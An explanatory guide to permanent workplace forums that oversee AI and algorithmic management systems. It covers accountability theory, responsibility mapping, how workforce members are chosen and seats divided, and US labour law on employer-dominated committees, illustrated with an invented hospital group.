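# Standing oversight forums for workplace AI systems: who sits on them, what they can do and what they tell the workforce

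## What a standing oversight forum is

A standing oversight forum is a permanent body inside an employer that reviews the AI and other algorithmic systems in use there and can question the people responsible for them. These systems draw up rotas, rank job applicants, measure how fast people work or advise staff on what to do next. Such forums owe much to older forms of workplace representation. The theory that best explains their purpose comes from public administration, where scholars have long studied how to make officials answer for what they do.

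Workplace AI here means any AI or algorithmic system that an employer uses on its staff or gives them to work with. This includes chatbots and machine-learning models (programs that derive their rules from data), and conventional software whose rules a programmer wrote. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief by Jeremias Adams-Prassl from a research project at Oxford, uses an equally broad definition. A broad definition is practical because some of the software that manages people may fall outside the legal definition of AI in the European Union's AI Act. If a forum's remit covered only "AI", its members could disagree about whether it included rota software, for example.

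Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of what managers do, such as hiring, scheduling, monitoring or rating. Adams-Prassl's definition covers collecting information to organise, monitor or evaluate work, and using it to "support, augment or fully automate" decisions about pay, hours, safety, promotion or dismissal. The word "support" means that the definition includes systems whose every recommendation a human manager signs off. Gig-economy companies pioneered the practice, and employers in retail, warehousing and healthcare have adopted it. It does not always harm workers. BT Group, a telecommunications company, built an algorithm to allocate jobs to its mobile repair staff, with their input. According to Adams-Prassl, the company saved money and the staff still had a say in their schedules. Productivity monitoring with wearable devices, however, often leads to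 more intense work, stress and unsafe practices.

### Frontline users and managed workers

A frontline user is a worker who uses a system's output in daily work, such as a nurse who receives alerts about patients who may be getting worse. A managed worker is someone about whom a system decides or advises, whether or not they use it. One person can be both, such as a nurse who answers alerts from one system during a shift assigned by another. The two positions give people different knowledge. Users notice when an output is wrong or useless, while managed workers know how a rota affects their sleep and childcare, often without having seen the software that produced it.

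Florian Cech's dissertation *Algorithmic Accountability* (Vienna University of Technology, 2023) makes a similar distinction. A bank employee who operates a credit-scoring system is an active user and may have to answer for how they use it, while the loan applicant has next to no influence over the system and does not have to answer for it. Cech warns that some companies hire low-paid "operators" for a practically automatic system, give them so little time that they can only agree with it, and then let them take the blame for its errors. A forum therefore has reason to check how much control a frontline user really has before holding that user accountable.

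In an invented example, a hospital group with 4,000 staff has bought a system that sets shifts from forecasts of patient numbers and flags employees whose recorded productivity is low. Ward managers are frontline users because they work from the rota and receive the flags. The nurses, porters and cleaners on the rota are managed workers. The personnel department chose the product, the IT department connected it to the hospitals' records, and the supplier updates it several times a year. The group has no oversight forum yet.

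### Accountability as a relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European Union institutions were subject to accountability. He complained that the word "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and he defined it narrowly as a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend their conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

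Some scholars think the last clause is unnecessary because reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility, even if the forum never uses it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", though, because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. A consequence can be a fine, a veto or bad publicity, and a different body may impose it, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. The forum also doesn't have to be the actor's superior; courts usually are not. In a workplace, staff representatives can therefore hold a personnel director to account although the director outranks them, and a committee that cannot switch a system off may still qualify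 as a forum if someone who can do so acts on its findings.

Maranke Wieringa applied this to algorithms in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020). Wieringa collected 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, picked out 93 as the core of the field and sorted their arguments under five points: the actor, the forum, the relationship between the two, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. The resulting definition, which *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) reproduces in full, describes a "networked account" that follows a system through the stages of its life. Decision makers, developers and users each have something to answer for, possibly to different forums inside and outside the organisation. An account can be modular, covering one aspect of the system, or integral, covering all of it. At the invented hospital group, the supplier might explain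 how the forecast works and the personnel department might explain what managers do with the flags, but nobody has to explain the combined effect of the two unless somebody demands an integral account.

A forum that lacks any one of the five may still look respectable. An accountable actor is any person or unit that decides on, builds, buys, runs or evaluates a system and must explain that conduct to the forum. Without one, the forum has nobody to question. The supplier can point to the settings that the hospital group chose, and the hospital group can point to the supplier's model. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Employers can reduce it with a system inventory and responsibility mapping. The inventory is a maintained list of the AI systems they use, with the purpose, data, owner and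 affected staff of each. Responsibility mapping lists every task connected with a system and who performs it, answers for it and has authority to change it.

Without a forum, the hospital group could only publish information about the system. It could post a description on its intranet for all 4,000 employees, but none of them would have the task of finding fault with it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, uses Wieringa's distinction between transparency, which amounts to "see for yourself how it works", and accountability, which requires the actor to explain how and why.

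If managers are not obliged to answer to the forum, they attend when it suits them and, as Cech points out, choose what kind of explanation to give. If nobody has settled the content and criteria of the account, the actor tends to report whatever it has already measured. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, observe that developers do most or all of the documenting and so choose which features and effects to record. Developers also have a motive for not looking, since they can be legally liable for dangers they knew about. The hospital group's managers could report precisely how accurate the patient forecast was and leave out how many night shifts fell to part-time staff. If no consequences can follow, the forum can question and judge the managers, but this will not change the rota.

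Bovens distinguishes consultation, which is input to a decision, from accountability, which comes after the fact and involves justification and judgement. He concedes that the line is thin in practice, because people adjust their plans when they expect to be questioned later. A workplace forum will normally do both, but asking staff for their views before buying a system does not amount to accounting for how it has run since.

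Bovens's definition has critics and rivals, and it leaves open who should sit on the forum. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on moral philosophy to argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action, or their representatives, should be among those entitled to demand an explanation. In algorithmic management, this supports giving seats to the workers being managed, rather than only to one or two experts speaking on their behalf.

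### What a forum needs in order to act

A body can formally have all five elements and still achieve nothing. Cech's explanation starts from the idea that a forum must be a critical audience, able to understand the conduct it judges. Access to the technology is not enough. He imagines an audit board with unrestricted access to the code and training data of a police facial recognition system. The board would still fail unless it could find out who uses the system, in which situations and under what constraints.

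He then borrows the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea that people act only if they believe that acting can achieve something. Members who expect their questions to lead nowhere will stop asking them. Cech concludes that a forum's means must be visible and demonstrably useful, not merely available. On this view, a right to see documents would do little for a committee if it were buried in an annex and never used. The argument is plausible, but it applies to workplace committees only by analogy, because Cech's two case studies concern an energy accounting system and a system that profiled job seekers for the Austrian employment service.

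Metcalf and colleagues worry about a forum that does act but gradually adopts the actor's point of view. They say this "inevitably" happens when only the actor and the forum are involved, especially where the actor carries out the oversight work itself. They add a third party, the public, which must be able to contest both the actor's documents and the forum's judgements, usually in court. "Inevitably" is strong, and they have regulators and American courts in mind, but the pressure is surely no weaker inside a company, where forum members depend on management for information and, in most cases, for their wages. There, the workforce as a whole takes the place of the public. Workers can seldom challenge a committee's conclusions in court, so their influence over the forum has to come from elections, their union or knowing what the forum has done.

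### Why the body is permanent

The main reason for a standing body is that systems change after they are approved. Suppliers send updates. Data change when a ward takes on different patients or staff begin to record their work differently, and a model may then perform worse than it did in testing, an effect that computer scientists call distribution shift. Cooper and colleagues connect this with accountability, because preparing for such conditions forces developers to state what they expect of the model. A system's uses can also change without any reprogramming. At the invented hospital group, a productivity flag that management introduced for planning staff levels could be used a year later in a disciplinary hearing.

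An impact assessment describes a system at one date. Adams-Prassl proposes that employers repeat it every year and also consult worker representatives whenever a change to a system is likely to affect working conditions. Assessments would then be less out of date, but somebody would still have to read and question them. Canada's government requires an assessment of the automated decision systems its departments use. Cech describes it as a questionnaire that turns answers into a risk score, with yes-or-no items such as whether the stakes of the decisions are very high. He finds that it provides no chance to question the answers, no judgement and no prospect of consequences.

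A company ethics board may last for years without being a forum in Bovens's sense. Typically, the company's leaders appoint it and ask it for advice on principles or selected projects, and the manager who runs the rota system has no duty to appear before it. If the board could summon that manager and follow up on the answers, it would be an oversight forum, whatever the company called it.

The one real advantage of an individual complaint is speed. Cech calls the complainant a "forum of one" and defends the idea because large bodies take months, while a person whom a system has wrongly singled out needs an answer now. But a single complainant cannot easily see whether the system treats other people the same way. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a man whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match. He can seek compensation for the arrest, but no legal route lets him demand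 that the police give up the biased training data behind it. Similarly, a nurse at the hospital group might get one flag deleted while the rule that produced it goes on flagging everyone who works part-time. Cech requires at minimum that the complainant can take the matter to a larger body, and a standing forum provides one.

### The kinds of body, and the questions they face

There are three kinds of standing oversight forum. One is the works council, a body elected by all employees of a workplace, with rights set by law. It can delegate AI matters to a committee of its members. In Germany, some matters fall under co-determination, meaning the employer may not act on them without the council's agreement or a ruling that replaces it, normally from a conciliation committee with a neutral chair.

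A joint committee has union and management members and is created by a collective agreement, which often gives each side the same number of seats. It has only the powers that the agreement gives it, as at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare provider.

Management can also set up its own AI committee and invite employees to join. Those employees serve with management's permission, and management can change the committee's remit or close it.

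An employer that wants any of these to work has much the same decisions to make. For the invented hospital group they come down to these questions:

- Who in the group, and at the supplier, must come and answer for the system?
- Who speaks for the nurses, porters and cleaners, and who chose them?
- How does something that a ward learns on a night shift reach the forum?
- Which members can follow the supplier's technical explanations, and whom can they call in from outside?
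- What do members get to see, and do they see it before management signs the contract?
- Can the forum stop the productivity flags, or only object to them?
- What do the rest of the 4,000 hear about it?
- Does any of this change the rota?

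## Finding the people who must answer for a system

Workplace AI systems are prone to the problem of many hands. Senior managers buy them, a vendor's developers build them, an IT department connects them to the employer's data, line managers act on their output, and others secure or evaluate them. As Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner argue in *Computer Says No* (2021), it is often unclear who is responsible for a particular decision, especially when some of these people work for other companies. In an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, 28% were concerned about unclear accountability in algorithmic management, which was narrowly the most common concern (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025).

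Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that nearly three-quarters of hospitals in the United States had more than one entity accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter had four or more. Sixty-six percent of hospitals named a committee or task force, the most common answer, and 60% named division or department leaders. Having several evaluators can help if each examines something different, but each may also assume that another has already looked.

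### How a responsibility vacuum arises

Adensamer and colleagues call it a "responsibility vacuum" when an organisation neglects to assign responsibilities. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, informatics specialists and legal experts about how hospitals look after AI once it is running. Nearly all discussed models getting worse over time, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. One computer scientist thought monitoring was not a researcher's role and considered the hospital's IT team, but concluded that IT staff were already overwhelmed by old software. A legal expert disliked leaving the job to doctors, and compared it to taking everybody off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Another interviewee had worked in an IT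 department where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The problem was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

These accounts seem to conflict with Chang and colleagues' brief, in which 79% of hospitals reported evaluating or monitoring predictive AI after introducing it. But both could be true, because a hospital that checks its systems once a year could truthfully answer yes to the survey. One chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that their institution had started with yearly checks because it had previously done nothing.

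Owens and colleagues suspect that hospitals, like developers, have a legal motive for not looking for problems. Their interviewees described people who knew about the problems and pressed on for fear of being "left behind". This is good evidence of haste but weaker evidence that hospitals want to stay ignorant. The sample was also small and drawn from people engaged in academic research. A forum can ask who is supposed to be checking without first settling the motive.

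Naming a person for every task may still not be enough. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) instead defines the vacuum as a situation in which someone has carried out a decision, but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the underlying material, so even an expert can lack it. The paper uses G for the number of decisions that need approval in a given period and H for the number that a person can properly check. If G is no larger than H, the person who approves the decisions can also answer for them. If G exceeds H by a large enough factor, people keep approving decisions they no longer understand.

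Suppose a ward manager in the invented hospital group receives 60 productivity flags a week and needs ten minutes to check each one against the employee's actual shifts. Checking them all would take ten hours. If the manager has only two, H is 12 and G is 60. The supplier could add a confidence score to each flag, but Romanchuk and Bondar's argument implies that this would make matters worse, because a manager short of time would read the score and skip the records.

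Their argument is theoretical and concerns AI agents that write software. They do not measure when review breaks down, and they limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. A disciplinary warning probably qualifies, but a shift that two nurses can swap does not. They give an organisation three options: slow down until people can check each decision, make somebody responsible for the results of a batch or a whole system, or let the system decide and accept the liability itself. Making one person responsible for the whole system suits a forum best, because members can then ask that person about the pattern in all 60 flags.

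### Responsibility without control

Adensamer and colleagues argue against making the last human in the chain responsible for everything, because "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." An employee who has to use a system, and can neither examine nor change it, cannot answer for discrimination in its recommendations. Even an employee with the right to overrule the system may have little scope to decide. Adensamer and colleagues note that staff at the Austrian employment service had to give an explanation if they disagreed with the algorithm's assessment of a job seeker, but not if they accepted it. Objecting therefore took time they could have spent with the job seeker.

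This doesn't excuse users altogether. Adensamer and colleagues also cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly, which made them less likely to follow wrong automated advice. It is fair to ask a ward manager to answer for issuing a warning based on a flag alone if the manager had time to check the flag and was free to disregard it, but someone else should have to defend the rule that produced the flag.

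People with more authority are accountable for more, even if they never worked with the software. Cooper and colleagues point out that corporate officers and the people who procured a system can be accountable because of their position, their resources or their ability to explain the system, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

### Mapping responsibility with VerA

Adensamer and colleagues turned these ideas into VerA, an online tool for responsibility mapping. It accompanies a set of guidelines for employers and works councils. The Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, funded the project and worked with the researchers on it. Users fill in five blocks of questions:

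1. They list every person or group involved with the system. These names, together with "nobody", are the possible answers to the later questions, and "nobody" is the default.
2. They assign the tasks: deciding whether to introduce the system, fitting it into the organisation's procedures, developing it, using it, keeping it secure, managing its data and evaluating it.
3. They enter who must solve the problem and bear the consequences if the system misses its targets, fits badly into existing procedures, gives rise to data protection complaints or suffers a security breach, or if somebody uses it incorrectly.
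4. They enter who has the authority to stop the system, change how people use it, correct its data and introduce security measures.
5. They record which channels for communication and complaints exist between the people and groups.

The software compares the answers and lists possible problems under six headings:

- tasks that nobody performs;
- evaluators who have other tasks connected with the system, and so a possible conflict of interest;
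- people who are responsible for an area but do not have the matching task;
- problems for which nobody is responsible;
- people who are responsible for an area but have no authority to make changes in it;
- missing channels for communication or complaints.

The German version of the paper, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?*, gives a fictional example in which a recruitment agency plans to use an algorithm to match people with vacancies. VerA's output shows that nobody has the task of fitting the algorithm into the agency's procedures or handling data protection complaints. One co-owner manages the data and helps to run security, but is also supposed to help evaluate the pilot. Two owners share responsibility for meeting the targets, which may cause trouble. The paper acknowledges that the output does not cover everything. For example, it is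 unclear how the agency's working group on algorithms fits into the company's own lines of responsibility. An employer that creates an oversight forum should expect the same question about where the forum fits.

VerA also includes no question about whether the person who approves decisions has time to understand them. A map could therefore show no problems even if a ward manager was signing off 60 flags in two hours. A forum can easily add a column for this. The tool suits organisations with a hierarchy and some division of labour, and its designers warn that it may not fit small or very flat ones.

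Nobody seems to have tested VerA in a workplace. The researchers planned case studies but postponed them because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and instead consulted academics and representatives of the Chamber of Labour and the Federation of Austrian Industries. In *Responsible Use of Algorithms*, St. Pölten UAS, Klausner's university, promised to develop the tool further using feedback from companies. The 2022 paper still described the tests as deferred, and no later field test appears to have been published. VerA is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet that employers who use it find problems they would otherwise have missed.

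### The hospital group's map

A simplified map for the invented hospital group might look like this:

| Task | Who performs it | Who answers for problems | Who can make changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system and renewing the contract | Personnel director | Personnel director | Personnel director |
| Building and updating the software | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Connecting it to hospital records | IT department | Head of IT | Head of IT |
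| Setting the rota rules and the threshold for flags | Head of workforce planning | Head of workforce planning | Head of workforce planning |
| Running wards on the rota and acting on flags | Ward managers | Ward managers | Head of workforce planning |
| Checking the effect of each update | Nobody | Nobody | Head of IT, who can postpone updates |
| Evaluating the system every year | Head of workforce planning | Personnel director | Personnel director |

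No one is responsible for checking updates. The head of IT can postpone an update, but has no duty to find out how it affects people's shifts and may not know how to. The forum should ask management to give someone that duty. Until management does, the chief executive, who could have filled the gap, should answer for it.

The ward managers have to answer for the rota if it leaves a ward short-staffed at night, but only the head of workforce planning can change the rules that produced it. The group should either let ward managers override the rota or make the head of workforce planning responsible for its faults.

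That person also reviews their own work, since the annual evaluation is supposed to assess the threshold they set for flags. They can choose which of the threshold's effects to measure.

The forum can use the map to decide whom to call. The head of workforce planning should explain the rota rules and the threshold, the head of IT the connection to hospital records, and the supplier the forecast. Ward managers should answer for how they use the flags. They can also describe how the rota affects their wards, without having to defend the rota itself.

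If they all come separately, each can pass the difficult questions to the next. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees suggested a model from American hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director as a single point of contact. The director can delegate some of the work but has to document the oversight and testing of laboratory tests. In the hospital group, the personnel director could take this role, with authority over the contract and the head of workforce planning. A junior "AI lead" without a budget would be in the same position as the ward managers.

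### Members or witnesses

The forum could give the people who answer for a system seats, or summon them when members want answers. A personnel director who is a full member can agree to a change in a meeting and then carry it out. Without such people, members may spend months waiting for replies. Talks at Kaiser Permanente have included too few people who make decisions about technology.

A personnel director with a seat on the forum would help to judge a system they had bought themselves. Shared membership can also make it unclear who is to blame. A computer scientist interviewed by Owens and colleagues recommended bringing a range of people into decisions about AI, partly because if they go wrong "you can all share the blame together". Sharing the blame may comfort a team designing a system, but it gives members of a forum little reason to find out who is at fault. The committees that evaluate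 AI in many American hospitals face a related difficulty. If a committee is accountable for the evaluation, some other body needs to question it.

Summoning people keeps the two roles apart. They should have to bring the relevant documents and attend themselves, because a deputy may be unable to promise anything. But summoning them may make meetings more adversarial and their answers more guarded.

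Recusal is an easy compromise in which the manager keeps a seat, answers questions about their own system and leaves before the other members discuss it and vote. In the hospital group, however, the personnel director and the head of workforce planning together have authority over four of the seven tasks in the table. If both had seats, they would miss much of the discussion, and any of their subordinates who stayed might hesitate to criticise them. Management should therefore fill at least some of its seats with senior people who had no part in the system, perhaps including the medical director. The same rule should apply to workforce members, since a nurse who helped to choose the threshold would also be judging their own work.

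A neutral chair can decide who has to leave and can insist that a manager answer the question. This helps most when both sides choose the chair. The chair can do little about a poor evaluation, having seen the same figures as everyone else, so the forum also needs a separate evaluator. The hospital group's internal auditors could take over the annual evaluation and report directly to the forum. They would know less about the system than the head of workforce planning, who should still supply and explain the data. But the auditors should choose what to measure and write the conclusions.

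A large employer's forum would probably work best if it summoned the people who run a system, kept its management seats for senior people who don't run it, and had someone independent evaluate it. A small employer where two managers decide everything may have to settle for recusal and an outside chair. These suggestions rest on reasoning about incentives, and no one seems to have tested the arrangements against one another.

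### Getting the supplier to answer

Employers often depend on the supplier to explain how a system works. In Chang and colleagues' brief, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. But suppliers can know little about how their products perform in a particular workplace. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how well a model works at a large academic health system and have "no idea" how it performs at a community care centre in southern Idaho.

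A supplier's obligations normally run to the employer that signed the contract, so it may owe the forum nothing. Cooper and colleagues describe a long-standing problem of "ownership without liability", in which software companies use their terms of service to deny responsibility for their products. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation, argues in its position paper *Positionen zum Einsatz von KI im Personalmanagement* (2020) that a "black box" system does not meet the information requirements of German works council law if nobody can explain to the council, on request, how it works. If that reading is right, an employer that fails to get an explanation from its supplier risks breaking the law.

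For the forum to be able to question the supplier, the purchase contract should include at least these terms:

- The supplier names someone who understands the system, will attend meetings when called, and will answer written questions by a fixed deadline.
- The supplier announces each update in advance and explains in plain language what it changes for staff, leaving time for the evaluator to test it.
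- The employer may show the documentation, settings and test results to forum members, the evaluator and any outside experts. These people can promise confidentiality, but the supplier cannot use confidentiality to exclude them.
- A schedule lists which rules the supplier fixes and which the employer sets, so that neither can blame the other.
- The supplier replies in writing to the forum's findings. If it refuses to answer, the employer may withhold payment or end the contract.

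With these terms, the hospital group's forum could ask the supplier how the software measures the productivity of someone who works half days, and ask the head of workforce planning why the threshold is the same for everyone.

A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a customer with 4,000 staff. The personnel director would then have to explain to the forum why the group should buy the product anyway. The group could also do more of the checking itself, as American hospital laboratories do when they validate tests developed elsewhere. It can compare forecasts with the number of patients who arrived, and count who receives the flags, without the supplier's code.

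In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, participants generally wanted vendors and healthcare providers to share the monitoring, and one did not want to leave vendors "to mark their own homework". Two thought it fair for vendors to compensate providers for the information the providers gather, for example with a discount. The hospital group could also ask for a discount, as long as its size did not depend on what the checks found.

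## Who speaks for the workforce

Workforce members of an oversight forum can be elected by all staff, appointed by a union, selected by management or chosen by lot. The method affects how freely they can question people who outrank them, because it determines whom they have to satisfy and who can remove them. *Take the Mic* (2025), a paper by the American advocacy organisation TechEquity, lists protection from reprisals among the conditions for effective worker voice. It also warns that many workers cannot take time off to be consulted, and that token involvement can amount to "participation washing", which at worst lends approval to harmful technology.

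### Election, appointment, selection and lots

Elected members answer to everyone who can vote, whether or not the voters belong to a union. Members of German works councils serve for four years, and voters cannot recall them over unpopular decisions. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, only a labour court can remove a member, and only for a gross breach of duty. A quarter of the eligible voters, the employer, a union with members in the workplace or the council itself can apply to the court for removal. The employer normally cannot dismiss a member with notice during the term or for a year afterwards, and needs the consent of the council or a court to dismiss one for serious misconduct. These protections would let a nurse on the council question a productivity threshold throughout the term, but voters would have to wait until the next election to replace a nurse who raised no questions.

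The employer can also challenge the election itself, as can a union represented in the workplace or any three eligible voters, according to *7 ABR 26/24* (2026), a ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht). They must do so within two weeks, and the challenge must rest on a breach of essential rules on voting, eligibility or procedure that could have affected the outcome. After two weeks, an unchallenged result stands even if the election was flawed.

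Union appointees answer to the union's leaders and, through them, to its members. The union can replace an appointee who is ineffective or has grown too close to management, without waiting for an election. It can also supply lawyers and research. American law forbids employers to punish employees for union activity, although someone who loses their job may wait a long time for a remedy. Many collective agreements also require just cause for dismissal. The main weakness is that a union speaks only for the jobs it represents. A hospital union for nurses may have no mandate from the porters and little reason to use its influence to help with their shifts.

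Employees selected by management for the forum answer to management, which can drop them at any time. They have only the protection from dismissal that the law gives every employee. Selection is quick, and a sensible manager may pick knowledgeable people and even known critics. Such a group can help find out why staff ignore an alert. But if its members keep quiet about productivity flags, their colleagues cannot replace them.

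A member chosen by lot has no voters or leaders to satisfy. Neither management nor the union can pack the forum with allies, and the draw can select people who would never stand for election. However, nobody can replace a passive member unless the rules allow it, and no organisation defends a member who is outspoken. An employer that used lots would therefore have to write protection from dismissal into the forum's founding agreement.

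Small draws can also be lopsided. If the invented hospital group drew five names from its 4,000 staff, there would be about a 77% chance of drawing no agency workers, who make up 5% of the total, and a 20% chance of drawing no support staff, who make up more than a quarter. Drawing separately within each group solves this. The American decision *Electromation, Inc* (National Labor Relations Board, 1992) describes a manufacturer that did something similar for a meeting with staff. The company picked three long-serving employees and three newer ones at random, then let in two more who had asked to come. It ran the selection itself, though, so employees had to trust that it was random.

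For the hospital group, electing representatives by occupational group looks best if no single union covers most of the staff. If one does, the union could appoint most of the representatives and staff outside it could elect the rest. In either case, the staff who chose a representative should be able to recall them, and management should not.

### What equal numbers secure

Parity means equal numbers of workforce and management seats. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* from the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union of federal staff, includes a model clause that makes parity a minimum. The AI committee "shall include one or more Union representatives" and must "at least have an equal number of union representatives as there are Agency representatives", where "Agency" means the government employer. If the agency sends three people, the union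 may therefore send five.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology (AI) in Education*, the Iowa State Education Association (ISEA), a union of school staff, proposes a committee with "an equal number of representatives from the Employer and the Union". Each side appoints its own members, including an AI expert where feasible, and the two sides appoint equal numbers of parents and of community members. In a note, ISEA tells negotiators to include any other unions at the same employer. The additional seats keep the numbers nominally even, but a parent appointed by the school district may well vote with the teachers.

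If each side votes as a block, parity prevents either side from passing a resolution alone. On a committee with five members from each side, like Kaiser Permanente's task force, a tied vote produces no decision, and the result then depends on who can act without one. A tie favors management if it can renew the supplier's contract without the committee's approval.

Both model committees can only make recommendations, so an equal number of seats gives the union less power than it seems to. Both clauses protect the union outside the committee by preserving its right to bargain, and ISEA's draft separately forbids the employer from adopting AI without the union's agreement.

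Neither clause settles who chairs the committee or what happens in a tie. A management chair with a casting vote would turn a five-to-five tie into a six-to-five win for management. If the chair alternated each year, each side would have a reason to postpone difficult items until its own turn. Two co-chairs without a casting vote avoid this, although they may disagree about the agenda. A neutral chair could control the agenda and the questioning, with ties sent elsewhere, for instance to an outside panel. An employer that sends ties to its chief executive instead should at least require written reasons.

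Equal seats do not guarantee equal attendance. A personnel director can usually rearrange a diary, but a nurse may be unable to leave a short-staffed ward. If each side has five seats and two workforce members miss a vote, management has a majority of five to three. Deputies would help, and so would a rule giving each side the same number of votes however many of its members attend.

Workforce members also need separate caucuses (meetings without management) to compare what they have heard on the wards, settle their differences and decide who will ask what. Otherwise a porter might learn only in a meeting with the personnel director that the nurses want the opposite of what the porters want.

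Serving on the committee takes time. ISEA's draft puts the quarterly meetings in working hours and protects union representatives from losing pay for attending them. It has no similar provision for preparation, which can take longer than the meeting if members have a supplier's documentation to read. If the hospital group gave each of its five workforce members one eight-hour day a month for reading, caucusing and meetings, the total would be 480 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. The group would also have to pay for cover, or colleagues on the ward would have to take on the extra work. It should also check that the system doesn't record the hours spent on committee work as low productivity and flag the members.

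### Dividing five seats among 4,000 people

The invented hospital group has 2,200 nurses, 1,100 support staff such as porters and cleaners, 500 administrative staff and 200 agency workers supplied by outside staffing firms. Suppose it divides the five workforce seats by the largest remainder method, which here means one seat for every 800 people. Each group gets a seat for every full 800 people, and the seats left over go to the groups with the largest remainders.

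| Group | People | People divided by 800 | Full seats | Remainder | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2,200 | 2.75 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Support staff | 1,100 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Administrative staff | 500 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Agency workers | 200 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The D'Hondt method, which German works council elections use when lists compete, would allocate the seats differently. It divides each group's total by one, two, three and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. The nurses would get three seats and the support staff one. Those two groups would tie for the fifth seat at 550 each, and the administrative staff, with 500, would get none. An employer should therefore choose the formula before anyone has worked out who benefits.

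Agency workers get no seat under either method. Under largest remainder, they would not win one outright until the workforce side had eleven seats. Yet they may be most at risk from the flags, because the group can stop booking an agency worker without dismissing anybody. German law lets agency workers vote for the works council at the business where they work if they are there for more than three months, but they cannot stand for election to it.

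The group could reserve a seat for agency workers by taking one from the nurses, who would then have 55% of the people and 40% of the seats. Or it could add a sixth workforce seat, and a sixth management seat to preserve parity. With one seat for 200 agency workers and one for 1,100 support staff, each agency worker would have five and a half times as much representation as each support worker. That is hard to justify on numbers alone, but one vote in twelve would have little effect on decisions, and without the seat the forum might never hear what happens to agency workers. They should elect the member themselves, and the contract with the staffing firm should prevent either company from ending that person's assignment because of what they say on the forum.

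Allocating seats by job category can leave other kinds of staff unrepresented. Part-timers, for example, work in every category and have the same threshold for productivity flags as full-time staff. The forum could reserve one of the three nurses' seats for a part-timer without adding a seat. Similarly, German law requires that the sex in the minority among the staff hold at least its proportional share of seats on any works council of three or more members. Too many such conditions would leave voters with hardly any choice, so the group should reserve seats only for people whom its systems affect differently.

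### The American ban on employer-dominated committees

An American company without a union may break the law if it sets up a committee and invites employees to join. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers, and Section 8(a)(2) forbids them to "dominate or interfere with" the formation or running of a labour organisation, or to support it with money or in other ways. Under the Act, a labour organisation includes any employee representation committee that exists, even partly, for "dealing with" employers about matters such as pay, hours or conditions of work. The committee needs no members, dues or contract to qualify. According to Louisiana Law Blog, the rule applies even where no union represents the staff.

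The leading case concerns Electromation, a maker of electrical components with about 200 employees. In late 1988 the company was losing money, so it changed its attendance bonus and replaced the next year's pay rise with lump sums. Sixty-eight employees signed a petition against the attendance policy. The company's president then proposed five "action committees" to a group of employees. He later testified that their reaction was "not positive". They accepted the idea when they understood that the company would not simply restore the old terms.

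Each committee was to have six employees and one or two managers, and the benefits manager coordinated them all. Staff could volunteer, but the company defined each committee's goals, fixed the number of places and paid members for their time. On the attendance committee, employees drew up a new bonus scheme, but the company's financial controller, who was also a member, rejected it as too expensive. They drew up a second scheme, which the controller thought affordable. The president never saw it because, by then, the Teamsters union had asked the company for recognition and management had withdrawn from the committees.

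The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, ruled in 1992 that the committees were a labour organisation and that the company had dominated them. It ordered the company to disband them, and a federal appeals court enforced the decision, according to ACC, an association of company lawyers. The Board stressed that its findings depended on all the circumstances together and that committees with other purposes might be lawful.

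A committee is likely to be unlawful if it is "dealing with" the employer, as Employer-Employee Law's *Section 8 Employee Committees as Employer-Dominated Unions* (2008) notes, citing later cases. In one of them, *E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (1993), the Board described dealing as a pattern in which employees make proposals and management accepts or rejects them. A group that only brainstorms or passes on information is not dealing with the employer, and neither is a committee that can decide a matter itself by majority vote, if managers are in the minority. For AI oversight, this means a company may be freer to give employees control of the rota rules than to set up a committee that advises on them.

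If the invented hospital group were a private American employer without a union, its managers could survey staff about the flags or hold open meetings. But a committee that managers designed, and that proposed a new threshold for them to accept or reject, would probably be illegal. Letting staff elect the members would not by itself make the committee legal, because Congress widened the definition to cover company schemes that were little more than a method of electing representatives. A committee that only checked how well the system forecast patient numbers would be legally safer, but its discussions would soon reach staffing and therefore working conditions. AFGE and ISEA don't face this problem because they represent staff, and public employers come under other laws.

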